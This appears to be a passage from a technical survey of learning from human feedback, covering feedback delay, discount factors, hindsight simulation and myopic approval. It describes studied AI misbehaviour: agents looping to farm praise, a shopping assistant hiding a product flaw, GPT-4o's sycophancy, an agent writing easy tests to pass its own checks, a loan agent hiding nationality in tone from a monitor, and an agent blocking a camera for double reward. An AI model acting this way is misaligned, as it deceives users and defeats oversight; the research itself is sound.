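The labels let the algorithm compare stretches of behaviour. Suppose stretch A led to an intervention at level 3, and stretch B led to none while the expert was intervening at level 2. A's errors must have added up to more than the level-3 threshold, and B's to less than the level-2 threshold, so A was worse than B. The algorithm learns a cost for each action from many such comparisons, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that is used to train reward models for language models. An action that appears in many harmless stretches gets a low cost even if it sometimes comes just before an intervention.

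With human experts on a simulated motorway, this method cut the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the road to 34%, from 85% when the agent only copied the experts' actions. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' own labels with the level of delay they had been asked to aim for, the share was 58%, so even rough labels helped. The method worked best on the motorway, where it had more than 2,200 interventions to learn from. At a simulated intersection, it reduced failures from 45% to 40% but did not increase how often the agent completed the task.

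Because people sometimes wait deliberately, the delay may also depend on the agent's policy, just as the size and sign of feedback do. Zhu and colleagues expect experts to wait longer as the robot improves, because they trust it to recover from small errors. But Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) report in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* that people in their own earlier experiment tended to correct a robot sooner when it seemed more competent, sometimes unnecessarily. Both may be right, since a robot that has recovered from past mistakes is different from one that merely looks skilled. Either way, a delay that the designer measures at the start of training may be wrong by the end.

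### What the timing reveals

If people choose when to step in, their timing contains information about what they want. Wang and colleagues tested this with data from 120 people who watched a robot arm put blocks into coloured holes. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at the wrong hole, and people could grab its gripper and move it at any time. They made 3,585 corrections.

Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict when a person would intervene, given the arm's path and an assumed goal. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the time of the correction. If all goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of goal g given a correction at time t is proportional to the probability of a correction at time t given g. For example, if the arm is heading straight for the red hole and somebody grabs it halfway, red is unlikely to be the goal, because a person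 who wanted red would have had no reason to intervene.

A second model inferred the goal from where the person grabbed the gripper and which way they first pushed it. The combined model raised the probability from timing to the power 0.8 and the probability from position to the power 0.2, then multiplied the two. Suppose the timing makes blue twice as likely as red, while the position makes red three times as likely as blue. The odds for blue are then 2^0.8 / 3^0.2 = 1.40, or a probability of 58%.

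For corrections that began in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the arm's path, the combined model estimated the goal more accurately than either model alone. When Wang and colleagues included corrections from the last tenth of the path, the combined model did worse than the position model alone. Many people intervened that late, when their hand was already near the right hole and timing added little information. Timing also didn't help after the person let go, because people usually released the gripper very close to the goal.

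Timing is therefore most useful when the robot has to respond before the correction is finished. However, the study used recorded data, and no robot acted on these inferences. The corrections were also physical, so they indicated direction. Timing might be more useful with a penalty button, which gives the agent less information, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

In one study, a network that used seven features of a robot's motion, including how directly and consistently it moved, generally predicted people's interventions better than one that used only the efficiency of the path. This raises doubts about delay curves, because people were responding to how the motion had developed, and there may be no single event from which to measure their reaction time.

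### Where a delay model goes wrong

A delay curve works best for quick reactions to obvious events, but difficult cases take longer to judge. The Mountain Car window ends at 0.6 seconds, so if a trainer hesitates for 0.8 seconds, the step they had in mind gets no credit and the signal goes entirely to later steps. These errors are systematic, because they are most common for the actions that are hardest to judge. Widening the window to 4 seconds would include the right step, but at 150 milliseconds per step, that step would get only 4% of the credit.

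Trainers also differ in how quickly they give feedback. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants a reflex test, clicking as soon as a screen turned green, but still used the same delay for everyone. A designer could use the test to set each person's delay, though it would measure only how fast they react to a colour, not how long they take to judge a move.

Some of Thomaz and Breazeal's participants gave feedback to encourage an action the agent had not yet taken. A delay curve assigns credit only to actions that came before the feedback, so the encouraged action gets none, however the designer adjusts the curve.

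Comments on a whole sequence break the assumption that each signal has one target. Knox and Stone accept that this will sometimes happen but expect the effect to be small, because the credit is spread over several steps. That is reasonable if the trainer meant two or three quick steps. But suppose the dog walks the nine-step safe route at 0.3 seconds per step and gets +1 at the end for the whole route. With a window from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the last three steps get credits of 0.33, 0.5 and 0.17, in order, and the first six get nothing, including the step up at the start that avoided the forbidden tiles.

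COACH's slow trace would reward all nine steps almost equally, but only because the trainer has a separate button for that trace. With a single button, the agent can't distinguish praise for the route from praise for the final step. It could ask the trainer afterwards how late the feedback was, as Zhu and colleagues did with their experts. They note that the expert can label these delays after all the data has been collected, so the questions needn't interrupt the training.

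## Should an agent count the praise it expects later?

An agent matches late feedback to the right action by considering what it did in the last second or so. It can also choose an action partly for the praise it expects to follow. The discount factor, γ, sets how much that later praise counts. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the feedback it predicts for its next action, as TAMER does, and researchers call such an agent myopic. Designers of programmed rewards rarely set γ below 0.9, but with human feedback, a value that high can keep an agent from ever finishing its task.

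### A dog two steps from its goal

Suppose the virtual dog is in a corridor, two steps from a goal that ends the run. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for a step back. If the dog walks straight there, it earns

1 + γ.

If it steps forward and back for ever, it earns +1 on every second step, which adds up to

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − γ²).

Pacing is worth more than finishing when γ² + γ > 1, or γ above about 0.618. Starting further away doesn't change this threshold, because the dog can walk to the last tile before the goal and pace there.

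| γ | Walking straight to the goal | Pacing for ever | Penalty for stepping back at which pacing stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | None needed |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.96 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.26 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 50.25 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 2 | Unlimited | 1 |

A penalty of 1 for stepping back removes the incentive to pace at every γ, because pacing forever is then worth 1 / (1 + γ), which is never more than 1. Increasing the reward for reaching the goal is much less practical. At γ = 0.99 the trainer would have to give a reward of about 50 for the last step, and at γ = 1 no reward would be large enough.

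The threshold also depends on what the trainer praises. If the trainer also gives +1 for stepping back, as many of Ho and colleagues' participants did, the dog does better by delaying the goal at any γ above 0.

A designer can build the penalty into the reward. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a model that learns a utility U for the agent's situation and uses its change, U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ), as the reward. When a person asked for a row of yellow fruit, the reward rose as the agent picked up a yellow fruit and fell when it picked up a red one, in line with people's marks. If U depends only on the current situation, a step back subtracts exactly as much reward as the step forward added.

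### Why a constant matters only if the task ends

Suppose two trainers agree about every step, but one is more generous. The strict trainer gives +1 for a step forward and −1 for a step back. The generous trainer adds 1 to each signal, giving +2 and 0. The dog finishes for the strict trainer at any γ, but it paces for the generous one once γ exceeds 0.618, as in the first example, because +2 and 0 are double the signals used there.

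In general, adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of a run of T steps by

c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ).

If c is positive, this grows with T, so generous feedback favours long runs, while a negative c favours short ones. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, every course of action gains the same amount, c / (1 − γ), so the best one does not change.

An engineer can make a task with a goal look endless to the agent by returning it to the start whenever it reaches the goal. The praise the agent earns on the next run then counts as a consequence of finishing the current one. Researchers call this a continuing task, while a task that does end is called episodic. In the continuing corridor, a dog that keeps walking to the goal earns +1 on every step, for a discounted total of 100 at γ = 0.99, compared with 50 for pacing.

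This doesn't remove every loop, because praise may be uneven as well as generous. If a trainer praises only three steps of a nineteen-step route, an agent that follows the full route earns praise about once every six steps, while one that moves back and forth over one of those three steps earns it every second step.

If two stretches of behaviour have the same length, the constant adds the same amount to both totals, so it can't affect which one a person prefers. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that a reward model fitted to such comparisons therefore has an arbitrary offset, which can determine whether the agent seeks or avoids the end of the task. Their partial remedy is to include stretches that continue past the end, with a reward of 0 for each later step, which helps to set the offset.

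Knox and colleagues also compared an agent that added up the learned values with one that took the highest-valued action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, they could tell which agent did better from whether the best available loop had a positive total and whether the ideal behaviour would end the task.

### How far ahead earlier agents looked

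*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) lists the discount factors that researchers had used with human feedback, some of which Knox and Stone could learn only by writing to the researchers. TAMER used 0 and Cobot used 0.7. Thomaz and Breazeal used 0.75, as did Suay and Chernova in a robot study. Two other projects used 0.9, and Pilarski and colleagues used 0.99.

With a γ of 0.99, Pilarski and colleagues' system discounted later praise steeply because it took a step every 5 milliseconds. Praise expected one second, or 200 steps, later counted for only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its full value. Its weight halved every 0.34 seconds. For an agent that takes a step every 0.8 seconds, the same γ would halve the weight every 55 seconds.

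Knox and Stone believed they were the first to notice this short-sightedness. Because trainers tend to give more praise than penalties, Knox and Stone suspected that longer-sighted agents would get caught in positive circuits, which are loops of behavior that earn more praise than penalties each time the agent repeats them.

### What happened in tasks that end

Knox and Stone took TAMER models learned from the recorded feedback of the 19 Mountain Car trainers and used them as reward functions for new agents with different values of γ. An agent that hadn't reached the goal after 400 steps started again. At γ = 1, all 19 models eventually produced the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. The agents often drove well at first and then got worse as they learned.

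Under all 19 models, the agent received more predicted praise per run at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so it was learning from the feedback. It collected the extra praise by staying away from the goal. However, the people had trained myopic agents and might have given different feedback to an agent that looked ahead.

The next experiment let trainers respond to the agent they were actually teaching. Knox and Stone built VI-TAMER, which learns a model Ĥ of the trainer's feedback as TAMER does, and then plans with it. Value iteration, a standard planning method, keeps a value V(s) for each state and repeatedly updates it by

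V(s) ← maxₐ [Ĥ(s,a) + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The agent takes the action for which the bracket is largest. At γ = 0 the planning term disappears, which is why *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the original TAMER as a special case of VI-TAMER. At any higher γ, the agent needs to know in advance where each action leads.

In the corridor, planning goes wrong within two sweeps over the tiles. Suppose γ is 0.99, the model has learned +1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, and all values start at 0. After the first sweep, both tiles have a value of 1. On the second, the far tile's value rises to 1.99. Stepping back from the last tile is then worth 0.99 × 1.99 = 1.97, while entering the goal is worth only 1, so the dog turns round.

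The task was a grid of 30 tiles. The start was next to the goal, but a wall between them made the shortest route 19 steps. VI-TAMER updated every tile about 40 times per step, which made its behaviour close to the best possible for the feedback it had received. Any failure therefore probably came from the choice of γ rather than poor planning. VI-TAMER counted silence as 0, unlike the 2009 version of TAMER.

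Knox and Stone analysed data from 42 people on Mechanical Turk, who each trained an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped when the agent had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Agents did worse as γ rose. Significantly fewer agents reached the goal five times at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0 (p = 0.03), and the evidence for a difference from γ = 0 was stronger at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006). The difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant, but those groups had only ten and eight trainers.

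In these episodic tasks, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to penalties than every agent with the same γ that reached it. As γ rose, agents began to fail at lower ratios. All trainers of myopic agents gave mostly praise, but most trainers of agents with a γ of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly penalties. One trainer whose agent had a γ of 0.9 noticed that it hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

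After training, Knox and Stone searched each trainer's feedback model for positive circuits and found at least one in 35 of the 42, or 83%. Even among trainers who gave mostly penalties, half had created one. Their published percentages disagree. The same article gives 86.6% in its preview of the results, and *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* gives 66.7%. The count of 35 is the most reliable figure because two of the papers report it in full. The 66.7% may be a mix-up, since it is also the share of trainers whose feedback was mostly positive.

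### Making the task continue

Knox and Stone then repeated the experiment. The only change was that the agent returned to the start whenever it reached the goal. After removing unusable sessions, they had data from 107 trainers. Agents succeeded about equally often at every γ below 1. At γ = 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal five times within 300 steps, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. A γ of 1 doesn't suit endless tasks, because the total future reward can grow without limit.

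The link between praise and failure also disappeared. At γ = 0.9 and below, agents that received a higher ratio of praise to penalties now did better. The change therefore had the effect expected from the argument about constants. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent by live human feedback.

Equal success alone gives a designer no reason to choose a far-sighted agent. A myopic agent is simpler to build because it needs no map, and it avoids positive circuits as long as it predicts the highest feedback for the right action on every tile. But the trainer has to teach it this for every tile it might visit. Once it had reached the goal, a far-sighted agent could in principle learn the whole route from a single +1 there and 0 everywhere else.

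Trainers may instead just mark each step as right or wrong, in which case a far-sighted agent would learn only a route. Knox and Stone therefore ran two further tests, without any more feedback, on the agents that had learned the task.

In the first test, the agents started from ten tiles off the best route, many of which an agent might never have visited. Agents with a higher γ reached the goal more often. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 agents reached it from all ten tiles within 100 steps. The difference might partly reflect experience, because agents with different values of γ may have visited different parts of the grid during training.

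They then blocked the best route two tiles below the goal. The agents had to find another way to the goal, again within 100 steps.

| γ during training | Agents that had learned the task | Reached the goal after the route changed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 | Not stated | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 9 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 |

This is better evidence that some agents had learned where the goal was, because the old sequence of steps no longer worked. But 10 of the 19 agents at γ = 0.99 still failed, although all of them had mastered the original route. The test also left out the trainer, who could have corrected a myopic agent with a few signals on the new route. Looking ahead is therefore most useful if the route may change after the trainer leaves.

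Poole and Lee see a trade-off in these results. VI-TAMER generalises better when the grid's layout changes, but also begins to show reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward without doing what the trainer wanted. They suggest testing whether both effects carry over to more complex tasks.

### When the agent can't plan everywhere

VI-TAMER can update all 30 tiles of a small grid many times a second, but a realistic task may have far too many states for that. Most practical algorithms update states near the agent more often than distant ones, which Knox and Stone call local bias. They tested its effect with a version of VI-TAMER that simulated 40-step runs from the agent's position and updated only the states along them.

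At γ = 0.99 in the continuing task, these agents took a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for ordinary VI-TAMER. The likely cause is again the surplus of praise. All values start at 0, so praise gives familiar tiles higher values than unexplored ones, and the agent goes back to them. The trainer can't correct this by praising tiles near the goal, because the agent doesn't go there. In maps of the agents' learned values, many distant tiles are still at 0, which fits this explanation.

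With local bias, making the task continue no longer clearly helped. Agents in the continuing and episodic versions reached the goal about equally often. Among agents that had reached it in the fewest possible steps, four of eleven in the continuing version later returned to a worse route, compared with seven of nine in the episodic version. That difference was only marginally significant.

Mountain Car gave a somewhat better result. Using the old recorded feedback and an algorithm that also had local bias, Knox and Stone found that the continuing version beat the episodic one at every γ of 0.3 or more. At γ = 0.99, it took about 153 fewer steps per run than the episodic version. But performance still dropped sharply above γ = 0.9, and the best γ, 0.7, wasn't significantly better than 0.

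One possible remedy is to start the agent with high expectations of everything it hasn't tried. Knox and Stone rejected this in 2013 because the agent would explore so thoroughly that it would seem to ignore its trainer. In their later article, they thought mild optimism might work.

Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, instead showed the agent the route once before training. The agent inferred a rough reward function from the demonstration, and the trainer then refined it with feedback. On the same 30-tile grid, with γ at 0.9 or 0.99, these agents learned the best route in three or four runs, compared with five to eight without the demonstration. The demonstration also reduced the total number of steps and the amount of feedback at every γ they tried.

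But one of the paper's authors did all the training and gave far more penalties than praise. Without a demonstration, 75% to 82% of the feedback was negative, depending on γ. The experiment therefore shows that a demonstration can guide an agent to unexplored tiles, but it doesn't show that a demonstration would help trainers who give a lot of praise, for whom local bias is worst.

### A second way to end the task

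In a task that ends only at the goal, a trainer can avoid positive circuits by giving only penalties. The agent then gets the highest return by finishing as soon as possible. This fails if the task can also end badly. Suppose a pit is three steps away and the goal is nine, and the trainer gives −1 for every step. At γ = 1, the return is −3 for falling into the pit and −9 for reaching the goal, so the agent heads for the pit. Knox and Stone also rejected automatically converting all feedback to negative numbers, because the agent would have to know beforehand that every ending was good.

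Knox and Stone added such a pit to the grid, nearer to the start than the goal was, and trained agents at γ = 0.99. Ordinary VI-TAMER again did significantly better in the continuing task than in the episodic one on all three measures. Its advantage over VI-TAMER with local bias was smaller than before.

In the episodic version, the agents with local bias reached the goal ten times more often than the ones that planned well (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that the agents with local bias were worse at finding positive circuits because they were weaker planners. Better planning makes an agent's behaviour worse if the total it maximises doesn't match what the trainer wants.

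They recommend myopic learning for practical applications, where local bias is hard to avoid, and far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a research goal. This advice is reasonable given their data, but nearly all of that data comes from one small grid and Mountain Car.

### Does the signal already include the future?

The right discount factor γ depends on what the trainer has already taken into account. If each signal rates only what happened on that step, the agent has to add up later signals to find out where the step leads. TAMER does not add them up, so it could fail to learn from such a reward in MacGlashan and colleagues' simulation. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* reports the same difficulty.

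If the trainer's feedback already accounts for future reward, an agent that adds up the feedback it expects later counts that reward twice. Suppose the only real reward in the corridor is +1 for entering the goal, γ is 0.99, and the trainer's feedback equals Q for the best possible behaviour. A step forward from the far tile gets 0.99. On the last tile, entering the goal gets 1 and stepping back gets 0.98, because the dog could still turn round and finish. A myopic agent enters the goal because 1 is more than 0.98. An agent that adds up these signals at γ = 0.99 expects about 98 from pacing back and forth forever and less than 2 from finishing.

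Subtracting the value of the best available action removes the problem. The result is the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. On the last tile, entering the goal now gets 0 and stepping back gets −0.02. The highest total an agent can get from any state is 0, so no loop can earn a positive total. Knox and colleagues prove that γ then does not affect which behaviour is best, and that the agent can just take the action with the highest signal.

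COACH uses a different advantage, which compares an action with what the agent currently does. This advantage can be positive at several steps of a loop while the agent is still behaving badly, so the proof doesn't show that adding it up is safe.

Developers of language models have made a choice similar to the one in TAMER. Knox and colleagues point out that developers trained ChatGPT and several other chatbots by scoring each reply by itself, as if γ were 0 from one turn of the conversation to the next. They consider this unjustified if people's preferences reflect only a reply's immediate reward, but reasonable if people judge how far a reply falls short of the best one available, since that judgement covers what the reply leads to. They cite their earlier work, in which the second account fitted people's preferences better than one based on summed rewards.

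## Should people judge behaviour at once or after its consequences are known?

Scoring each chatbot reply on its own makes sense if raters can foresee its consequences. Often they can't, and their expectations may come from the chatbot itself.

Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant for the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The shop sells one for $1,438 and another, without 8K, for $1,010. If the assistant recommends the first, the customer rates the advice 4 out of 5 because they had hoped to pay less. If it recommends the second and hides the missing feature, the customer rates the advice 5. A week after delivery, the customer would still rate the honest advice 4 but the dishonest advice 1. The assistant would therefore learn to hide the missing feature if trained on ratings given at the checkout, and to be honest if trained on ratings given a week after delivery.

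The later rating reflects what happened instead of what the customer expected, but it is harder to use. A delay curve that covers a few seconds of reaction time can't link it to the right conversation, so the company has to record which conversation led to which purchase. Even then, a rating of 1 could be due to any of the assistant's replies, or to a fault in the product, such as a dent in the case. Late ratings also slow training. If the company waits a week for ratings before each round, ten rounds take more than two months. If it doesn't wait, the ratings apply to an earlier version of the assistant.

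### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, and that their relative weights shape the result. The update that made its model more sycophantic added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable responses.

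An added signal can have this effect without any change to the primary one. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.4w and 0.6 + 0.9w, so the flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds 0.4. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

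OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the thumbs signal contributed. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The account doesn't describe a version of the model trained without the thumbs signal, which would be the most direct test.

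Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Users' immediate reactions had helped to create the fault, so a test based on such reactions was unlikely to expose it.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help less with flattery than with false claims about a product. A buyer who was told that a television has 8K soon discovers that it doesn't, but a flattered user may never learn that the praise was undeserved.

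### Judging after a simulated outcome

Three months before the GPT-4o update, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed a way to get judgements informed by consequences without waiting for the real ones. In their method, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a user talks to an assistant and makes a decision. A world model, which predicts outcomes, then simulates what happens next. An evaluator judges the conversation only after seeing the simulated outcome.

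Their formal argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let z be the customer's state of mind afterwards and s the state of the world, such as whether the television has 8K. EU(s,z) is the customer's expected utility, which depends on s and on what the customer goes on to do. An immediate rating reflects the foresight value,

Σₛ b(s|z) EU(s,z),

where b(s|z) is the probability the customer assigns to each state. A rating after a simulated outcome reflects the hindsight value,

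Σₛ P(s) EU(s,z),

where P(s) is the probability the world model assigns to it. The assistant's words change z, so they can raise the foresight value just by changing what the customer believes. They can't change P(s) if the designer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt. They still affect what the customer does, and that is the effect the assistant should get credit for.

For example, suppose buying the cheap television is worth +1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the customer thinks there is a 20% chance that it does, the foresight value of buying it is −0.6. If the assistant falsely claims that it has 8K and this raises the customer's estimate to 95%, the foresight value becomes +0.9. A world model that isn't given the conversation still puts the chance at 20%, so the hindsight value stays at −0.6 and the assistant gains nothing by lying.

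Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant has no incentive to distort the world model's prediction, even if the prediction is inaccurate. But an inaccurate prediction can still lead to the assistant being rewarded for bad advice. If the world model wrongly gives the cheap television a 90% chance of having 8K, recommending it has a hindsight value of +0.8, so training reinforces the recommendation.

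They also prove a result about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. Suppose the evaluator sees N steps of the outcome and chooses between two conversations whose true difference in return is ΔR. The probability of preferring the first then lies within

σ(β[ΔR ± γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)]),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), β is how reliably the evaluator picks the better option, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards. For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the error term is 18 at N = 0, about 2.2 at N = 20 and 0.09 at N = 50. At γ = 0.99, it is still about 120 after 50 steps, so outcomes that matter far into the future need a much longer simulation. The theorem covers only the error from stopping too early and doesn't cover errors in the simulation itself.

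### Shopping with and without hindsight

Liang and colleagues trained small language models as shopping assistants. Each shop had three products, whose features were visible to the assistant but not to the customer. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. In the main version, the customer learned only whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

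The customer's true utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. The results below are for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
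| After outcomes simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

When trained on immediate feedback, the assistant left its simulated customers almost entirely satisfied but worse off than if they had bought nothing. Training it with hindsight left them less satisfied but better off. Assistants that recommended restaurants and courses showed a similar pattern.

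Next, 200 people shopped with assistants based on Llama-3-8B. Each person received a requirement, chose questions about products from a short menu, and decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and Liang and colleagues used these returns to measure regret.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained with hindsight |
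|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the immediate ratings, in the first row, would have thought the two assistants equally good, but the differences in the other rows are large and statistically significant.

However, participants typically took about five minutes, spent no money of their own and never used a television. The study shows that people change their rating when they learn they were misled, but not how they would rate a product after living with it for a month. People also didn't supply the feedback used in training. In a separate check, the larger model's preferences matched those of the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios tested, which is encouraging, but ten is a small sample.

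Evaluators with hindsight also missed some concealment. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, for $950 and $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and the racks were adjustable, so an evaluator who learned only about that dishwasher would have had no reason to complain, even though the true utility was 770/950, or 0.81. To catch the omission, the evaluator would need to see the products the customer didn't buy.

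The simulation was unusually easy because the outcome depended on a single recorded fact. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture complex, multi-stage processes, and simulating these would also require predicting what people do. According to *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), a description of a user can look reasonable but omit information needed to reproduce their behaviour. The paper's method tests each description by simulating a conversation and comparing it with the real one. A designer using simulated hindsight would need similar checks against real outcomes, and would therefore still have to wait for some of them.

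### Bad luck and blame

A late rating can also penalise good advice. If the manufacturer mislabels a television and the assistant honestly repeats the label, the customer may still rate the assistant 1. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) criticises training methods for language model agents that learn only from what happened after an action, because their signals don't show whether the agent could have anticipated the outcome. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) trains a model to make better predictions before it acts. The teacher is a copy of the model that has information from the completed interaction.

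Other recent work uses the consequences of actions for credit assignment. *RELACE* (2026) calculates the probability that the model assigns to an action the agent has already chosen, first without and then with information about the final outcome. If the probability of opening a product page rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the model is given the information that the customer ended up with the right television, this suggests that opening the page helped. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison using the immediate consequence of each action, including in a simulated web shop.

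In *ReLiveGym* (2026), agents work through weeks of replayed events, and after each simulated day one method gives them a record of their past commitments and the settled outcomes. Methods like this provide recorded outcomes, not a person's second opinion. They may help assign a customer's late rating to the right reply, but they don't show whether the rating judges the advice fairly.

### Judging each step in advance

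Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make the opposite recommendation for future AI systems whose strategies people may not understand. In their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, an overseer rewards each step according to how useful they expect it to be. The agent never learns from what the step later leads to. At each step it maximises

r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Like TAMER, MONA leaves looking ahead to the person giving the feedback.

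The purpose is to prevent reward hacking that combines several steps. In the first of three tests, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Another model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but ignored how much of the problem they covered.

Suppose the program has to recognise isosceles triangles. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, a program that always answers "yes" passes every one. Suppose also that the agent's honest attempt would pass only six of ten varied tests. The reward for writing tests counts for a tenth as much as the reward for the program, so varied tests lead to a total of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and easy ones to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours the easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for writing tests, which is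 0.1 in both cases, so it favours neither.

The experiment's results matched this prediction. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write easy tests and scored well on them, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but wrote better programs.

In the second test, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. For instance, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. The MONA agent didn't use nationality,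 and scored about as well as is possible without it.

The third test was a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that, in the original released data, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera 91.5% of the time. MONA never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. But MONA had an ideal overseer in this test, because the approval was calculated exactly from a policy that already behaved as intended.

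### The cost of relying on foresight

An agent trained with MONA can't learn to prefer a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move made in a match by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move baffled experts at the time and later turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it, since few overseers would have approved.

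The loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the value of the best possible behaviour from the next state onwards, MONA finds an optimal policy. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from that state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume perfect optimisation. They also measure success by the specified reward, so an optimal policy can still be undesirable.

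Heath replaced the ideal overseer with one trained on examples. In the best such run, the agent never exploited the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This probably overstates how much the learned overseer reduces performance, because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They advise developers to monitor for reward hacking first, and to consider MONA when they can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them all.

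### Which is easier to exploit?

Both groups accept that an agent can manipulate a person's forecast. Farquhar and colleagues state that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well. The shopping assistant's lie takes only one reply, so MONA wouldn't prevent it if the overseer believed it. Farquhar and colleagues consider such single-step exploits easier to detect and prefer to address them by giving overseers better tools. They think rewards based on outcomes are more dangerous because they let an agent learn strategies that nobody understands.

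To demonstrate this, they changed the loan test so that approval for a summary depended on the decision a frozen model made after reading it. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though it was still optimising one step at a time. They present this as a concrete failure of hindsight feedback. The result shows that an agent can exploit an outcome-based reward, but it doesn't test RLHS directly, because no evaluator judged whether the outcome was acceptable. Liang and colleagues didn't compare RLHS with MONA.

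Whether the forecast or the outcome is easier to fake depends on what the agent controls. A shopping assistant controls most of what the customer knows but can't give a television 8K resolution, so the outcome is harder to fake. In the programming task, the agent writes the tests that define success, so the outcome is easier to fake. Judging in hindsight would work there too if the evaluator saw how the program performed on tests the agent didn't write.

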